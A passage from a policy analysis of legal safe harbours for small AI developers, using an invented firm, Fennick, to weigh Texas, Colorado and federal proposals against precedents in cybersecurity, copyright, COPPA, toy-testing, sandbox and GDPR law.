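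Fennick loses nothing directly, because the old exemption was for deployers and Fennick is a developer. Its customers might lose something. A clinic with 20 staff that used the hiring tool would have to notify applicants and explain rejections, and it would probably ask Fennick to help write the explanations.

### Dropping a duty or defending against it

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the affirmative defences matters less than it appears to, because clearer duties make them less necessary. A company can check whether it has sent a customer a list of known limitations, but would have found it much harder to know whether it had used reasonable care.

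The savings also differ in size. Suppose the old duties would have cost Fennick $40,000 a year and the new documents cost $10,000. Fennick saves $30,000 every year, whether or not anybody complains. Suppose also that the old defence would have saved Fennick $200,000 if the state took action, and that there was a 2% chance of this each year. The defence would have been worth an average of $4,000 a year, and Fennick would have had to follow a recognised framework to use it. On these invented figures, Fennick is better off with both the old duties and the defence removed.

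Narrowing a duty is likely to be worth more than adding a defence whenever the duty is expensive and enforcement is rare, because it saves money for every company the duty no longer covers, while a defence helps only companies that are accused of a breach. California's privacy regulator achieved something similar when it narrowed its rules on automated decisions.

But the repeal may save less than the example suggests. Job applicants can still bring claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, so a careful developer would keep testing for bias. Alston & Bird expect that many companies may continue their assessments voluntarily. Companies that had already prepared for June 2026 cannot recover what they spent. The repeal also disadvantages job applicants, since an impact assessment might have revealed that a tool was biased before it rejected anybody.

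Two less prominent provisions could help small developers considerably. If an applicant sues over discrimination, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large hospital chain could refuse to buy Fennick's hiring tool unless Fennick agreed to cover the chain's liability, and a team with few customers would find it hard to say no.

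### Claims that remain open

Every one of these protections leaves a developer exposed to some kinds of claim.

| Claim or cost | Texas HB 149 | Colorado SB 26-189 | RISE Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty under the state's AI law | Cure period and defences | Cure period until 2030 | Unclear |
| Injured patient's negligence claim | No protection | No protection | Immunity, if a professional used the tool |
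| Discrimination claim under state law | No protection | Liability limited to the developer's share of fault | Unclear |
| Customer's contract claim | No protection | Voids some terms that shift liability | Unclear |
| Claims under other states' laws | No protection | No protection | Overrides the claims it covers |
| Legal fees before a ruling | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Contract claims are easy to overlook. If Fennick promised the clinic that its tool would catch 99% of urgent messages but it caught only 97%, the clinic could sue for breach of contract even if Fennick had a complete defence under the state's AI law. A small company can reduce this risk by promising less, but it may then lose the sale to a competitor that promises more.

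A state can also protect developers only from claims under its own law. A defence under Texas law has no effect on a claim under Colorado law, and neither state can exempt a company from federal law, including the rules against discrimination in hiring. The RISE Act would offer broader protection, because a federal law can override state ones. HB 149 does override city and county rules on AI, so small teams don't have to follow different local rules within Texas.

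Legal fees may be the most serious gap in the protection for a company with little cash. A defence that depends on "substantial" compliance usually requires evidence, so Fennick would have to hand over its records, answer questions under oath and perhaps hire an expert. If this cost $150,000, a company with $1 million in assets would have spent 15% of them by the time it won. The video-sharing site Veoh won its copyright case under a safe harbour but went bankrupt during the litigation.

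### A break-even test

A developer can estimate whether a safe harbour is worth its price with a simple formula:

yearly value = p × (r × min(L, A) + D)

Here p is the chance in a given year that somebody brings a claim the safe harbour covers, and r is how much the safe harbour reduces the developer's chance of losing. L is the loss if the developer loses, A is the value of the developer's assets, and D is the legal costs the safe harbour saves. The term min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

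Suppose p is 2%, L is $10 million and D is $100,000. Suppose also that the developer would lose 60% of such cases without the safe harbour and 10% with it, so r is 50%. These inputs are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for small AI developers. For a team with $1 million in assets, the value is

0.02 × (0.5 × $1,000,000 + $100,000) = $12,000 a year.

For a firm that could pay the full $10 million, it is

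0.02 × (0.5 × $10,000,000 + $100,000) = $102,000 a year.

The table compares these values with the $60,000 cost used earlier as an example.

| | Team with $1 million in assets | Firm able to pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages avoided | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected legal costs saved | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly value | $12,000 | $102,000 |
| Cost of qualifying | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Gain or loss | −$48,000 | +$42,000 |

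The same protection is worth more than eight times as much to the richer firm. A safe harbour meant for small developers could therefore mostly protect large ones.

The small team would break even only if its chance of a covered claim were 10% a year ($60,000 ÷ $600,000), or about one claim every ten years. The richer firm would break even at about 1.2%. If the chance stayed at 2%, a developer would need assets of $5.8 million before the protection was worth $60,000.

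If Fennick could qualify by publishing documents, as under the RISE Act, for $10,000 a year, the small team would instead come out $2,000 ahead. Protection against a state penalty is worth less than protection against injury claims because the sums are smaller. With a single $200,000 penalty and the other inputs unchanged, the formula values the protection at $4,000 a year. That could still justify keeping good test records for Texas, but not commissioning an annual audit.

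The protection can also increase legal costs. A clear immunity might end a case within weeks, but a disputed one adds another issue to argue. If the dispute increased Fennick's legal costs by $100,000 instead of reducing them, the protection's value to the small team would fall from $12,000 to $8,000.

### The judgment-proof problem

The gap between the two firms comes from the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell described in a 1986 paper of that name. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do will treat a $10 million accident as though it cost only what the company owns. Shavell argued that such a company takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity and has too little reason to buy liability insurance.

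Suppose a monitoring system costs $30,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 million injury from 2% to 1%. The system prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. If companies had to pay for every injury they caused, a firm with $10 million would buy it. A team with $1 million would not, because it could lose at most $1 million and the system would save it only $10,000 a year in expected damages.

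The problem is milder under negligence law, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would regard the monitoring system as reasonable care, buying it would remove the team's whole expected liability of $20,000, which is still less than the system costs. A team with $2 million in assets would avoid $40,000 in expected liability, so it would buy the system.

Fear of lawsuits is greatest for firms with the most to lose. This weakens the usual case for safe harbours, which assumes that the fear will persuade developers to meet a standard in return for protection. A team with little to lose may ignore both the lawsuits and the safe harbour, even if its product is dangerous. Direct safety rules can reach that team if someone enforces them before an accident.

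### What the formula leaves out

Founders may care about a lawsuit far more than the formula implies. The formula values the loss of a $1 million company at $1 million, but the founders might lose their jobs, their savings and several years' work at once. An investor with stakes in 50 start-ups can absorb one failure much more easily than a founder can. Many founders would reasonably pay more than $12,000 a year to avoid a small chance of ruin.

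A start-up may also be worth much more than the assets a court could seize. Fennick might have $1 million in cash and equipment, but investors might value it at $8 million because they expect it to grow. If a judgment closed the company, its owners would lose the $8 million. Using that figure for A, the safe harbour would be worth $82,000 a year to them, which is more than the $60,000 cost. The break-even result can therefore depend on how confident the owners are in the company's future.

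Insurance has a similar effect. If Fennick had $5 million of liability cover in addition to its $1 million in assets, a claimant could collect up to $6 million, and the safe harbour would be worth $62,000 a year. Most of the benefit would go to the insurer at first. Fennick would gain only if the insurer reduced premiums for companies that qualify.

Attracting customers may be the strongest reason to qualify. If a certificate won Fennick one contract with an annual profit of $60,000, it would pay for itself even if Fennick never used it in court. But that value would come from marketing, and Fennick might get the same benefit from a certificate that carried no legal protection. The formula also leaves out the time founders spend on a lawsuit, which can cost a team of eight as much as the lawyer does.

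### Who pays the injured patient

The most serious objection to shielding developers is that injured people may go without compensation. By the formula, the richer firm gains $102,000 a year, of which $100,000 is money it would otherwise have expected to pay claimants and $2,000 is saved legal costs.

Defenders of the RISE Act can reply that the patient could still sue the clinic. The bill's findings emphasise that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use, and a clinic is more likely than a start-up to have insurance. That reply holds if the nurse ignored a warning that the tool was unreliable in Spanish, but not if the clinic also took reasonable care, because then the patient may have nobody to sue. A clinic that knows it will bear the whole risk might also avoid products from small developers, or demand that they promise to cover its losses.

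The legal protection could still benefit the public if the qualifying standard prevented enough injuries. At a cost of $60,000, the standard would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million injury by 0.6 percentage points. Publishing a model card would have no effect unless someone at the clinic read it, but it might achieve that reduction if a nurse read it and checked the Spanish messages herself.

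The objection is weaker against the Texas and Colorado laws. They mainly protect developers from penalties paid to the state, and Colorado's SB 26-189 expressly preserves existing remedies, including product liability claims. These laws leave the patient's rights intact, so they do little for a developer that fears an injury claim.

A legislature could do better by limiting the damages small developers owe than by abolishing them. Suppose a developer that met the standard had to carry $2 million of insurance, and a court could not award more than that. A patient with a $10 million injury would receive up to $2 million from Fennick's insurer, compared with at most $1 million from an uninsured Fennick. The founders would no longer risk losing the company. The same limit would leave people injured by a rich developer's product worse off, because they could otherwise collect the full $10 million,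 so the legislature would have to restrict it to small firms.

Fennick would have to pay for the insurance on top of the cost of meeting the standard. Given a 2% chance each year that Fennick faces a claim and a 60% chance that it loses, the insurer would expect to pay out $24,000 a year, and would charge more than that to cover its own costs.

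## How small firms fared under other safe harbours

Texas's AI defences are less than a year old and most other AI safe harbours are still bills, so small AI firms have had little chance to use one. Legislators have offered similar protection in other fields since the 1990s. The closest match is a group of state cybersecurity laws, which reward companies for following published frameworks, including one from NIST.

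### Ohio's defence against data-breach lawsuits

Ohio's 2018 law was the model for most of these laws. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has to write and follow a cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. If the publisher revises the framework, the company has a year to update its programme. The law has no size limit, but a small company can scale its programme to its resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

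In return, a company that suffers a data breach gets an affirmative defence to tort claims that blame poor security. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) points out that the company has to prove its programme met the requirements. That may be difficult, because NIST's framework has no standard certification process, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Akron Legal News adds that the law does not specify what effect the defence has at trial.

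The burden of qualifying depends heavily on what a company already does. Fennick handles patients' messages for clinics, so it already has to follow HIPAA's security rules. Ohio accepts conformity with those rules in place of a general framework, so Fennick would need little more than a well-kept written programme. A start-up outside health care or finance might have to build a programme from nothing. Lawyers quoted in *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Dissent, 2021) thought some companies would ignore the incentive because of that burden.

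Nobody knows how many small firms use the defence. Companies do not register for it or tell the state that they qualify, so their reliance on the law becomes visible only if somebody sues. *Carrot or Stick*, a Government Technology article written several years after the law passed, reported that the law's co-sponsor, Bob Hackett, was unaware of any court case testing it. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the recognised frameworks, said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response to the law.

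Ohio's legislature expected the law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts resolve others sooner, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). Hackett suggested that it might be deterring claimants. That could explain a lack of rulings, but so could hardly anyone using the law. Courts can also end cases on other grounds. Nelson (2024), in *Ohio Federal Court Dismisses Data Breach Lawsuit*, describes a class action against a vinyl window maker that failed because the claimants lacked standing, the right to bring the case in federal court. A judge who dismisses a case for that reason does not need to examine the company's security programme.

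The best available evidence on small firms comes from Indiana, where an attempt to introduce a safe harbour had failed. Shackelford and colleagues surveyed organisations there and found that only 17% of those with up to 50 staff used an outside framework for security decisions, compared with 48% of larger ones. The survey had 197 complete responses, about 6% of the organisations invited. Those that replied may have cared more about security than the rest, so the true figure for small firms could be lower. Most small firms would need to do a lot of work before they could use a defence like Ohio's.

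The same survey suggests that insurers' security requirements may reach as many small firms as frameworks do. Among the small organisations, 36% had cyber insurance, and 46% of those said their insurer required particular security measures. About 17% of the small organisations therefore faced such requirements, the same share that used a framework. An insurer can also check the measures before a breach, which an Ohio court cannot.

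### Texas's version for small businesses

In 2025, Texas passed SB 2610, which covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information. The law appears in the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) and sets three levels of requirements.

| Employees | What the programme must include |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified requirements, including password policies and staff training |
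| 20 to 99 | Moderate requirements, including a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security |
| 100 to 249 | Compliance with a recognised framework and any applicable industry rules |

The law may be stricter for a company of eight than the lowest level in the table suggests. A separate clause requires every programme to conform to a recognised framework, whatever the company's size. Under a literal reading, Fennick would need both the simplified measures and a framework, and because it is subject to HIPAA, it would also have to conform to HIPAA's rules. A court might decide that the legislature meant the simplified measures to be enough. Until one does, a cautious lawyer would tell Fennick to prepare for the stricter reading.

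A company that proves it had a suitable programme at the time of a breach does not have to pay exemplary damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Claimants can still recover their actual losses. Suppose a breach at Fennick costs patients $300,000 and a jury would have added $200,000 as punishment. The safe harbour would save Fennick the $200,000, but it would still owe $300,000, almost a third of its annual revenue.

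Texas generally allows exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and a company with a sound security programme is unlikely to have been grossly negligent. The safe harbour therefore mostly protects companies from a penalty that their precautions had already made unlikely, so the value of the protection in the break-even formula is close to zero.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which defends companies in breach cases, calls the Texas law the weakest of its kind. Its *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* argues that exemplary damages are seldom at issue and that claimants are less likely to sue small businesses. The second point may be becoming outdated, as Workplace Privacy Report's *Texas Enacts Liability Shield from Punitive Damages for Certain Small Businesses* (2025) notes recent suits against small and midsize businesses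 over breaches that affected relatively few people. But more lawsuits would not make this safe harbour much more useful, because the claimants would mostly be seeking compensation rather than exemplary damages.

NFIB, a small-business lobby group, welcomed Texas's cybersecurity bill as a way to encourage investment in security (*Small Business Owners Thank Texas Legislature for Sending Cybersecurity Bill*, 2025). The measure covers only claims that arose after August 2025, and no court rulings or figures on its use appear to have been published.

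### Other states' cybersecurity laws

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states that limit liability after a cybersecurity incident. The terms differ greatly between states. In Connecticut, trial lawyers objected to an affirmative defence, so legislators protected companies only from punitive damages, much as California's legislators weakened SB 813.

Iowa kept the defence but requires a company to spend at least as much on its cybersecurity programme as its maximum probable loss from a breach. If Fennick put that loss at $400,000, it would have to spend at least 40% of its revenue to qualify, even if it never had a breach.

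Tennessee's 2024 law protects private companies without requiring them to follow a framework or prepare a file. A company is not liable in a class action over a cybersecurity event unless it caused the event through gross negligence or wilful and wanton misconduct. This is probably the easiest of these laws for a small team to use, but it protects careless companies as much as careful ones, as long as they are not grossly negligent. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe-harbour bills in the same year.

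Even a generous defence may not change what small firms do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks that use AI, argues that liability matters more to large organisations, which often employ lawyers to assess it. Small ones may not know they could be sued, and so would have no reason to look for a defence. The paper recommends subsidised security services for organisations that lack money and expertise.

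### Copyright and the failure of Veoh

Courts have tested the American safe harbour for copyright far more thoroughly. Congress created it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 to protect online services whose users might upload other people's work. Without this protection, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so 1,000 songs could cost a service from $750,000 to $150 million.

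A service that hosts users' material has to take several steps to qualify:

- It registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. This costs $6 and lasts three years.
- It adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers and tells its users about it.
- When a copyright owner sends a valid notice identifying the material, it removes the material promptly.
- If the user disputes the complaint, the service can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued the user.

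It must also act if it learns of specific infringing material, even if no one has sent a notice. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It has no general duty to search for infringement.

A small website can complete the formal steps for the copyright safe harbour in an afternoon. The Copyright Office's directory lists the services that have registered an agent but does not sort them by size, so it does not show how many small firms rely on the protection.

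Veoh, a video-sharing start-up in San Diego, raised about $70 million from investors who included Michael Eisner, the former head of Disney. It removed videos when it received complaints and later added software to block copies of known works. Universal Music Group sued it in September 2007 anyway, arguing that Veoh knew its site contained infringing videos and had not done enough about them.

A federal judge ruled in September 2009 that the safe harbour protected Veoh against Universal's lawsuit. The company filed for bankruptcy five months later. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2011, and again in a revised opinion in March 2013, too late to help the business. Universal had also sued several of Veoh's investors, but the courts rejected those claims.

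Veoh's founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed the company's failure on the distraction of its legal battles and the state of the economy. Veoh also had to compete with YouTube, so it might have failed even without the lawsuit. Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over copyright in 2007, and they didn't settle until 2014, but Google owned YouTube and could pay its lawyers for as long as necessary.

Universal's case against Veoh took so long partly because the important conditions depended on disputed facts. A company can easily prove that it registered an agent, but Universal's lawyers could argue at length over whether Veoh knew about particular videos, removed them quickly enough or could control what its users did. A vague standard for AI developers would lead to the same kind of dispute.

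Veoh is one company, and most services never face such a lawsuit. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, draws on surveys and interviews with online services and copyright owners. Many services still received so few notices that staff could read each one, and service providers generally considered the safe harbour essential to their business. These findings are better evidence of the safe harbour's everyday value than a count of court victories, though the participating services were not a random sample and had an interest in keeping the law.

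The researchers also found that some large services did much more than the law required, such as filtering uploads automatically or giving copyright owners tools to remove material directly. Smaller services worried that courts or copyright owners would come to expect the same from them. Such expectations can make a safe harbour more expensive even if the law doesn't change. The RISE Act's comparison with "industry peers" could have a similar effect on AI developers.

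Services also removed material when they doubted the complaint, because they feared damages. In a separate sample from more than 108 million removal requests, the researchers found almost 30% questionable. About 4% plainly targeted the wrong material. The services kept their protection by complying, but users lost lawful posts.

### Industry programmes for children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), also from 1998, requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Its safe harbour works through private certifiers, as several AI proposals would. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can approve private programmes to oversee the companies that join them.

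Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014) sets out the conditions for approval. A programme's rules must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own. The programme must review each member's practices every year, deal with consumers' complaints and discipline members that break the rules.

A company that wants to join kidSAFE, one of the approved programmes, pays for membership before it is audited, so it spends money without knowing whether it will pass. There is no official figure for what the programmes charge. Members get a friendlier enforcer, because in most circumstances the programme's own review and disciplinary procedures apply "in lieu of formal FTC investigation and law enforcement", as the FTC put it when it approved a programme run by Aristotle International.

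Members of the programme have the same duties as other companies and also pay a membership fee. The FTC's *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Final Rule* (2025) estimates that a new company needs about 60 hours to prepare its privacy notices and, under the amended rules, another 10 to write a data retention policy. For a small app maker, the programme's practical advice may be worth more than its protection, since the FTC investigates few companies of that size.

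Few companies seem to use the safe harbour programmes under COPPA, the US children's online privacy law. The FTC estimates that about 6,140 companies must follow the COPPA rules, and it has approved six programmes. One of them, PRIVO (2021), reported reviewing several hundred apps, games and websites at least twice a year. If all six programmes covered 500 services each, and each service belonged to a different company, they would still cover fewer than half of the companies. The real share is probably much lower, because one company often runs several apps.

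It is also uncertain whether certified services treat children's data better. *Betrayed by the Guardian* (2020) tested 13 Android parental-control products. kidSAFE had certified three of them, and all three sent data to outside companies. One of the three, FamilyTime, sent Facebook a child's name, email address and phone number, at least partly scrambled. Sharing data does not by itself prove a violation, but parents would probably not expect it from a certified product.

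Serge Egelman, a privacy researcher at Berkeley, told a Senate hearing that certified apps were just as likely as others to violate the law. PRIVO disputes this in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*. PRIVO sells certification and Egelman co-founded a company that tests apps, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

In early 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle, one of the certifiers, that they were concerned about how it monitored members (Millar and Marshall, 2021). Aristotle announced on June 1 that it was leaving the scheme, and the FTC removed it from the approved list in August. This was the first removal, according to National Law Review's *FTC Takes Aristotle International Off the COPPA Safe Harbor List* (2021), and it came more than 20 years after the law passed. The FTC warned of a conflict of interest when an organisation is funded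 by the companies it oversees.

Aristotle's members lost access to the favourable treatment they had paid for, including any that had followed the rules carefully. Ball's proposal would face the same problem if a government revoked an AI certifier's licence.

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, proposed replacing "lifetime approvals" with routine reviews and votes, according to IAPP's *Oversight, Transparency of COPPA Safe Harbors Debated*. The FTC's milder 2025 amendments require each programme to publish a list of its members and certified services, update it every six months, and report every three years on how it assesses members. The lists should eventually show how many small companies take part. Legislators creating an AI safe harbour could require that information from the start.

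### Small-batch toy makers

American toy makers got a different kind of help. After a wave of recalls over lead paint in 2007, Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring independent laboratories to test children's products. Makers of handmade toys objected that they sold too few toys to cover the laboratory fees.

Suppose a workshop sells 100 copies each of 20 designs at $25 apiece, for $50,000 in revenue. If a laboratory charges $400 to test each design, the workshop pays $8,000, or 16% of its revenue. A factory that sells 100,000 copies of one design at the same price would pay $400, or 0.016% of its revenue.

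Congress added relief for small-batch manufacturers in 2011. A maker qualifies if its revenue in the previous year was no more than $1 million, adjusted for inflation. The relief covers products made in quantities of no more than 7,500 units. The maker registers with the Consumer Product Safety Commission each year, free of charge, and may then skip outside testing for some hazards, such as certain chemicals in plastic. It must still certify that its product meets the limits on those chemicals, but can rely on its own tests or documents from its suppliers.

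The relief does not cover the hazards that Congress considered most serious. Even the smallest workshop must have a laboratory check for lead in paint and for small parts that could choke a child, and cribs and dummies get no relief either. Our invented workshop might therefore still pay for some tests on each toy.

This relief is closer to a tiered duty than to a safe harbour, because it does not protect a maker that sells a dangerous toy. It lowers the maker's costs every year, even if nobody sues. The commission's registry records who claims the relief, but not how many of them would have closed without it, and no study appears to compare the survival of makers on either side of the limits.

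An AI law could copy the distinction between hazards more easily than the limit on units, because a small team's software can reach any number of customers. A legislature might let small developers test most office tools themselves but require outside testing for software that decides which patients need urgent care. Fennick would then get no exemption from its most expensive test.

### The UK's financial sandbox

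The strongest evidence that special treatment helps young firms comes from a sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016 for companies that wanted to try new financial products on real customers. Applicants had to show that their product was innovative, could benefit consumers and was ready to test, and that they needed the sandbox to test it. Those admitted got a case officer and, where appropriate, a restricted licence, individual guidance or a waiver of some rules. The FCA agreed customer safeguards with each firm.

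In the first year of the FCA's regulatory sandbox, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Giulia Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that had not entered. It also found that entering increased a firm's chance of raising any capital by about 50%, so a 10% chance would become about 15%. A later version found that admission also improved survival.

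Simply comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox would have exaggerated these effects, because the FCA selected promising firms. Suppose 100 firms apply. Forty are strong and have a 60% chance of finding investors, while 60 are weak and have a 20% chance. If the regulator admits 30 of the strong firms but doesn't help them, 60% will still find investors, compared with about 26% of the firms left outside. The sandbox would wrongly appear to have more than doubled a firm's chances.

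The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, which let Cornelli and colleagues account for selection. They compared the change in each firm's fundraising after entry with the change at similar firms, including some that the FCA admitted later. These later entrants had passed the same selection process, so they were a much fairer comparison than rejected applicants.

A start-up may apply when its product is nearly finished, which is also when it would start looking for money. The comparison therefore cannot fully separate the effect of admission from the effect of reaching that stage. Still, the results are better evidence than any available for the cybersecurity laws or the COPPA programmes.

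The researchers attribute the effect partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to information, since investors learn something about a young company when a regulator has examined it. The benefit might therefore shrink if the FCA admitted every firm. A sandbox that takes 50 firms a year also cannot support an industry of small developers.

Texas's AI sandbox, created by HB 149, lets approved participants test a system for up to 36 months without penalties under the state laws that the programme waives. They have to report every quarter, and HB 149's own bans, such as the one on intentional discrimination, still apply. In an EU sandbox, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens there. Access is normally free for small firms, and they can use the authority's final report to help show that they comply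 with the act.

British financial firms often need the FCA's authorisation before they can trade, so admission to its sandbox was a sign to investors that a firm was on its way to a licence. Most AI application builders need no licence. Fennick could launch its tool in Texas now without one, so an investor might learn little from its decision to join the state's sandbox and report to the state for three years. Admission to an EU sandbox may be a stronger sign for high-risk products, which have to meet the AI Act's requirements before they go on sale. It is too early to measure the effect on investors in either Texas or the EU.

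### Why some rules helped more than others

A small firm benefits most from a safe harbour if it knows in advance that it is protected and would certainly have paid the cost that the safe harbour removes.

| Rule | When a firm learns whether it is protected | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's cybersecurity defence | When a court rules | Damages in some suits over a breach |
| Texas SB 2610 | When a court rules | Exemplary damages |
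| Copyright safe harbour | When a court rules, if an owner sues | Damages for users' infringement |
| COPPA programmes | When it joins | Most formal FTC investigations |
| Small-batch relief | When it registers | Some laboratory fees, every year |
| UK sandbox | When the FCA admits it | Some of the cost and uncertainty of launching |

The toy makers' relief does best on both counts. No study has measured its results, but the saving follows directly from the laboratory's price list. Ohio's defence does badly on both, because a company has to maintain its programme for years to protect itself against a lawsuit that may never come, and even then does not know whether a judge will find the programme good enough. The copyright safe harbour is also uncertain in court, but it is still worth having for almost any service that hosts users' material, because qualifying costs very little and the damages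 it removes are very large.

Making a safe harbour easier to enter also carries risks. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a paper on data law, describes how hard it is to calibrate a conditional safe harbour. Firms will not respond if the conditions are too heavy, but if the protection is too broad, they take less care and other people bear the risk. Iowa's spending condition is an example of the first problem, while Tennessee's shield risks the second.

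The small-batch rule avoids much of this trade-off because it relaxes how a maker proves that a toy is safe, but not how safe the toy must be. The COPPA programmes also keep the same standard, but they depend on certifiers paid by their own members, and one certifier, Aristotle, stayed on the approved list for nine years. A legislature that wanted the certainty of certification without that risk could let small AI developers register and test low-risk products themselves, and then pay for random checks out of public funds. The American cybersecurity safe harbours needed no such funding because they leave the checking to the courts.

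## How small firms fared under privacy and securities rules

The best measurements of how regulation affects small firms come from two bodies of law, neither of which has a qualifying safe harbour. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed nearly the same duties on firms of every size since May 2018. American securities law sets lighter requirements for small listed companies and, since 2012, for newly listed ones.

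The GDPR governs how organisations use information about people in the EU, wherever those organisations are based. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must keep the data secure, report serious breaches and answer people who ask to see or delete what it holds. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Firms can get a certificate under the GDPR, but they remain just as responsible for complying. A regulator only has to consider the certificate when deciding on a fine, so certified firms get less in return than members of the COPPA programmes do.

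A politician who promises to help small firms might mean lower costs, more new firms, or a smaller market share for large firms. One can happen without the others. Suppose one large company and ten small ones sell message-sorting tools to clinics. A simpler rule might save each small company €20,000 a year without leading anyone to start another. If five start-ups did enter but signed up only a few clinics, the large company's market share would hardly change. Its share might fall because a second large company entered the market, but that would not help the small ones.

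### What the GDPR cost

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, followed 37,304 firms through the records of a large cloud-computing provider. They compared firms that used data centres only in Europe with similar firms that used them only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms' data storage had fallen by about 26% and their use of computation by 15%, relative to the American firms.

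Data would have had to become an estimated 22% more expensive, on average, for firms to cut back this much, but the effect on their total running costs was far smaller.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Other services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Running costs rose so little because firms spend much more on computation than on storing data, and even more on staff and equipment. If Fennick's running costs were €900,000 a year, a 0.62% rise would be about €5,600. Across all EU firms in these industries, the total is €18.1 billion a year.

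This estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as securing it and answering people's requests. It leaves out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which burden small firms most. Even among the costs they could measure, Demirer and colleagues found smaller increases at larger firms. Their sample includes only firms that were steady customers of the cloud provider before 2018, so it cannot show whether the GDPR discouraged anyone from starting a business.

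Fixed costs should also affect profits. In a 2022 working paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies around the world with more and less exposure to European markets, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They estimated that the GDPR cut exposed companies' profits by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell almost twice as much as the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

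Some of that loss may have nothing to do with compliance costs. For example, a company might have €1 million in sales and €100,000 in profit. If it loses 2% of its sales, or €20,000, and can cut its spending by only €12,000, its profit falls by 8% even if it spends nothing on compliance. A safe harbour could spare such a company some fines or paperwork, but it could not restore its lost sales.

A safe harbour that protected small firms only from GDPR fines would be worth little to most of them. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000, and most of those were for small businesses.

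An AI law would also create fixed costs. But the GDPR covers almost every firm with European staff or customers, while many AI laws apply only to certain uses or to the largest models. The average effect of such a law could therefore be smaller than the GDPR's, even if it cost the firms it covered just as much.

### The exemption that few firms could use

The GDPR has one concession for small firms. Organisations must normally keep a written record of what personal data they use, why they use it and who receives it, but those with fewer than 250 employees are exempt. On paper, the exemption covers nearly every business in Europe.

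The exemption does not, however, cover any use of data that is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive information such as health data. A bakery with five employees pays them every month, so its use of their data is not occasional and it needs a record of its payroll. Almost any firm with staff or regular customers is in the same position. Fennick cannot qualify for its main product, because it handles patients' messages every day.

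In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the size limit for the GDPR's record-keeping exemption to 750 employees. Firms below the limit would need to keep records only for uses of data likely to create a high risk. Dropping the test of whether the use is occasional would help far more firms than raising the limit, because it would exempt small businesses, such as a bakery, that use personal data regularly but at low risk. A firm that uses health data on a large scale, such as Fennick, might gain nothing, since European regulators tend to treat that use as high-risk. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments to become law.

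An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose a legislature exempted developers with fewer than 50 staff unless their product "affects a person's health, work or finances". The exemption could cover most AI start-ups, yet most of those with paying customers might still have to comply. Before passing such a law, legislators could check how many of 20 real start-ups would qualify.

### Less money for young companies

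The GDPR may have made it harder for new companies to find investors. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in EU and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. EU start-ups closed fewer deals and raised less money per deal, relative to American ones. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reported early estimates of 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal. For companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19%.

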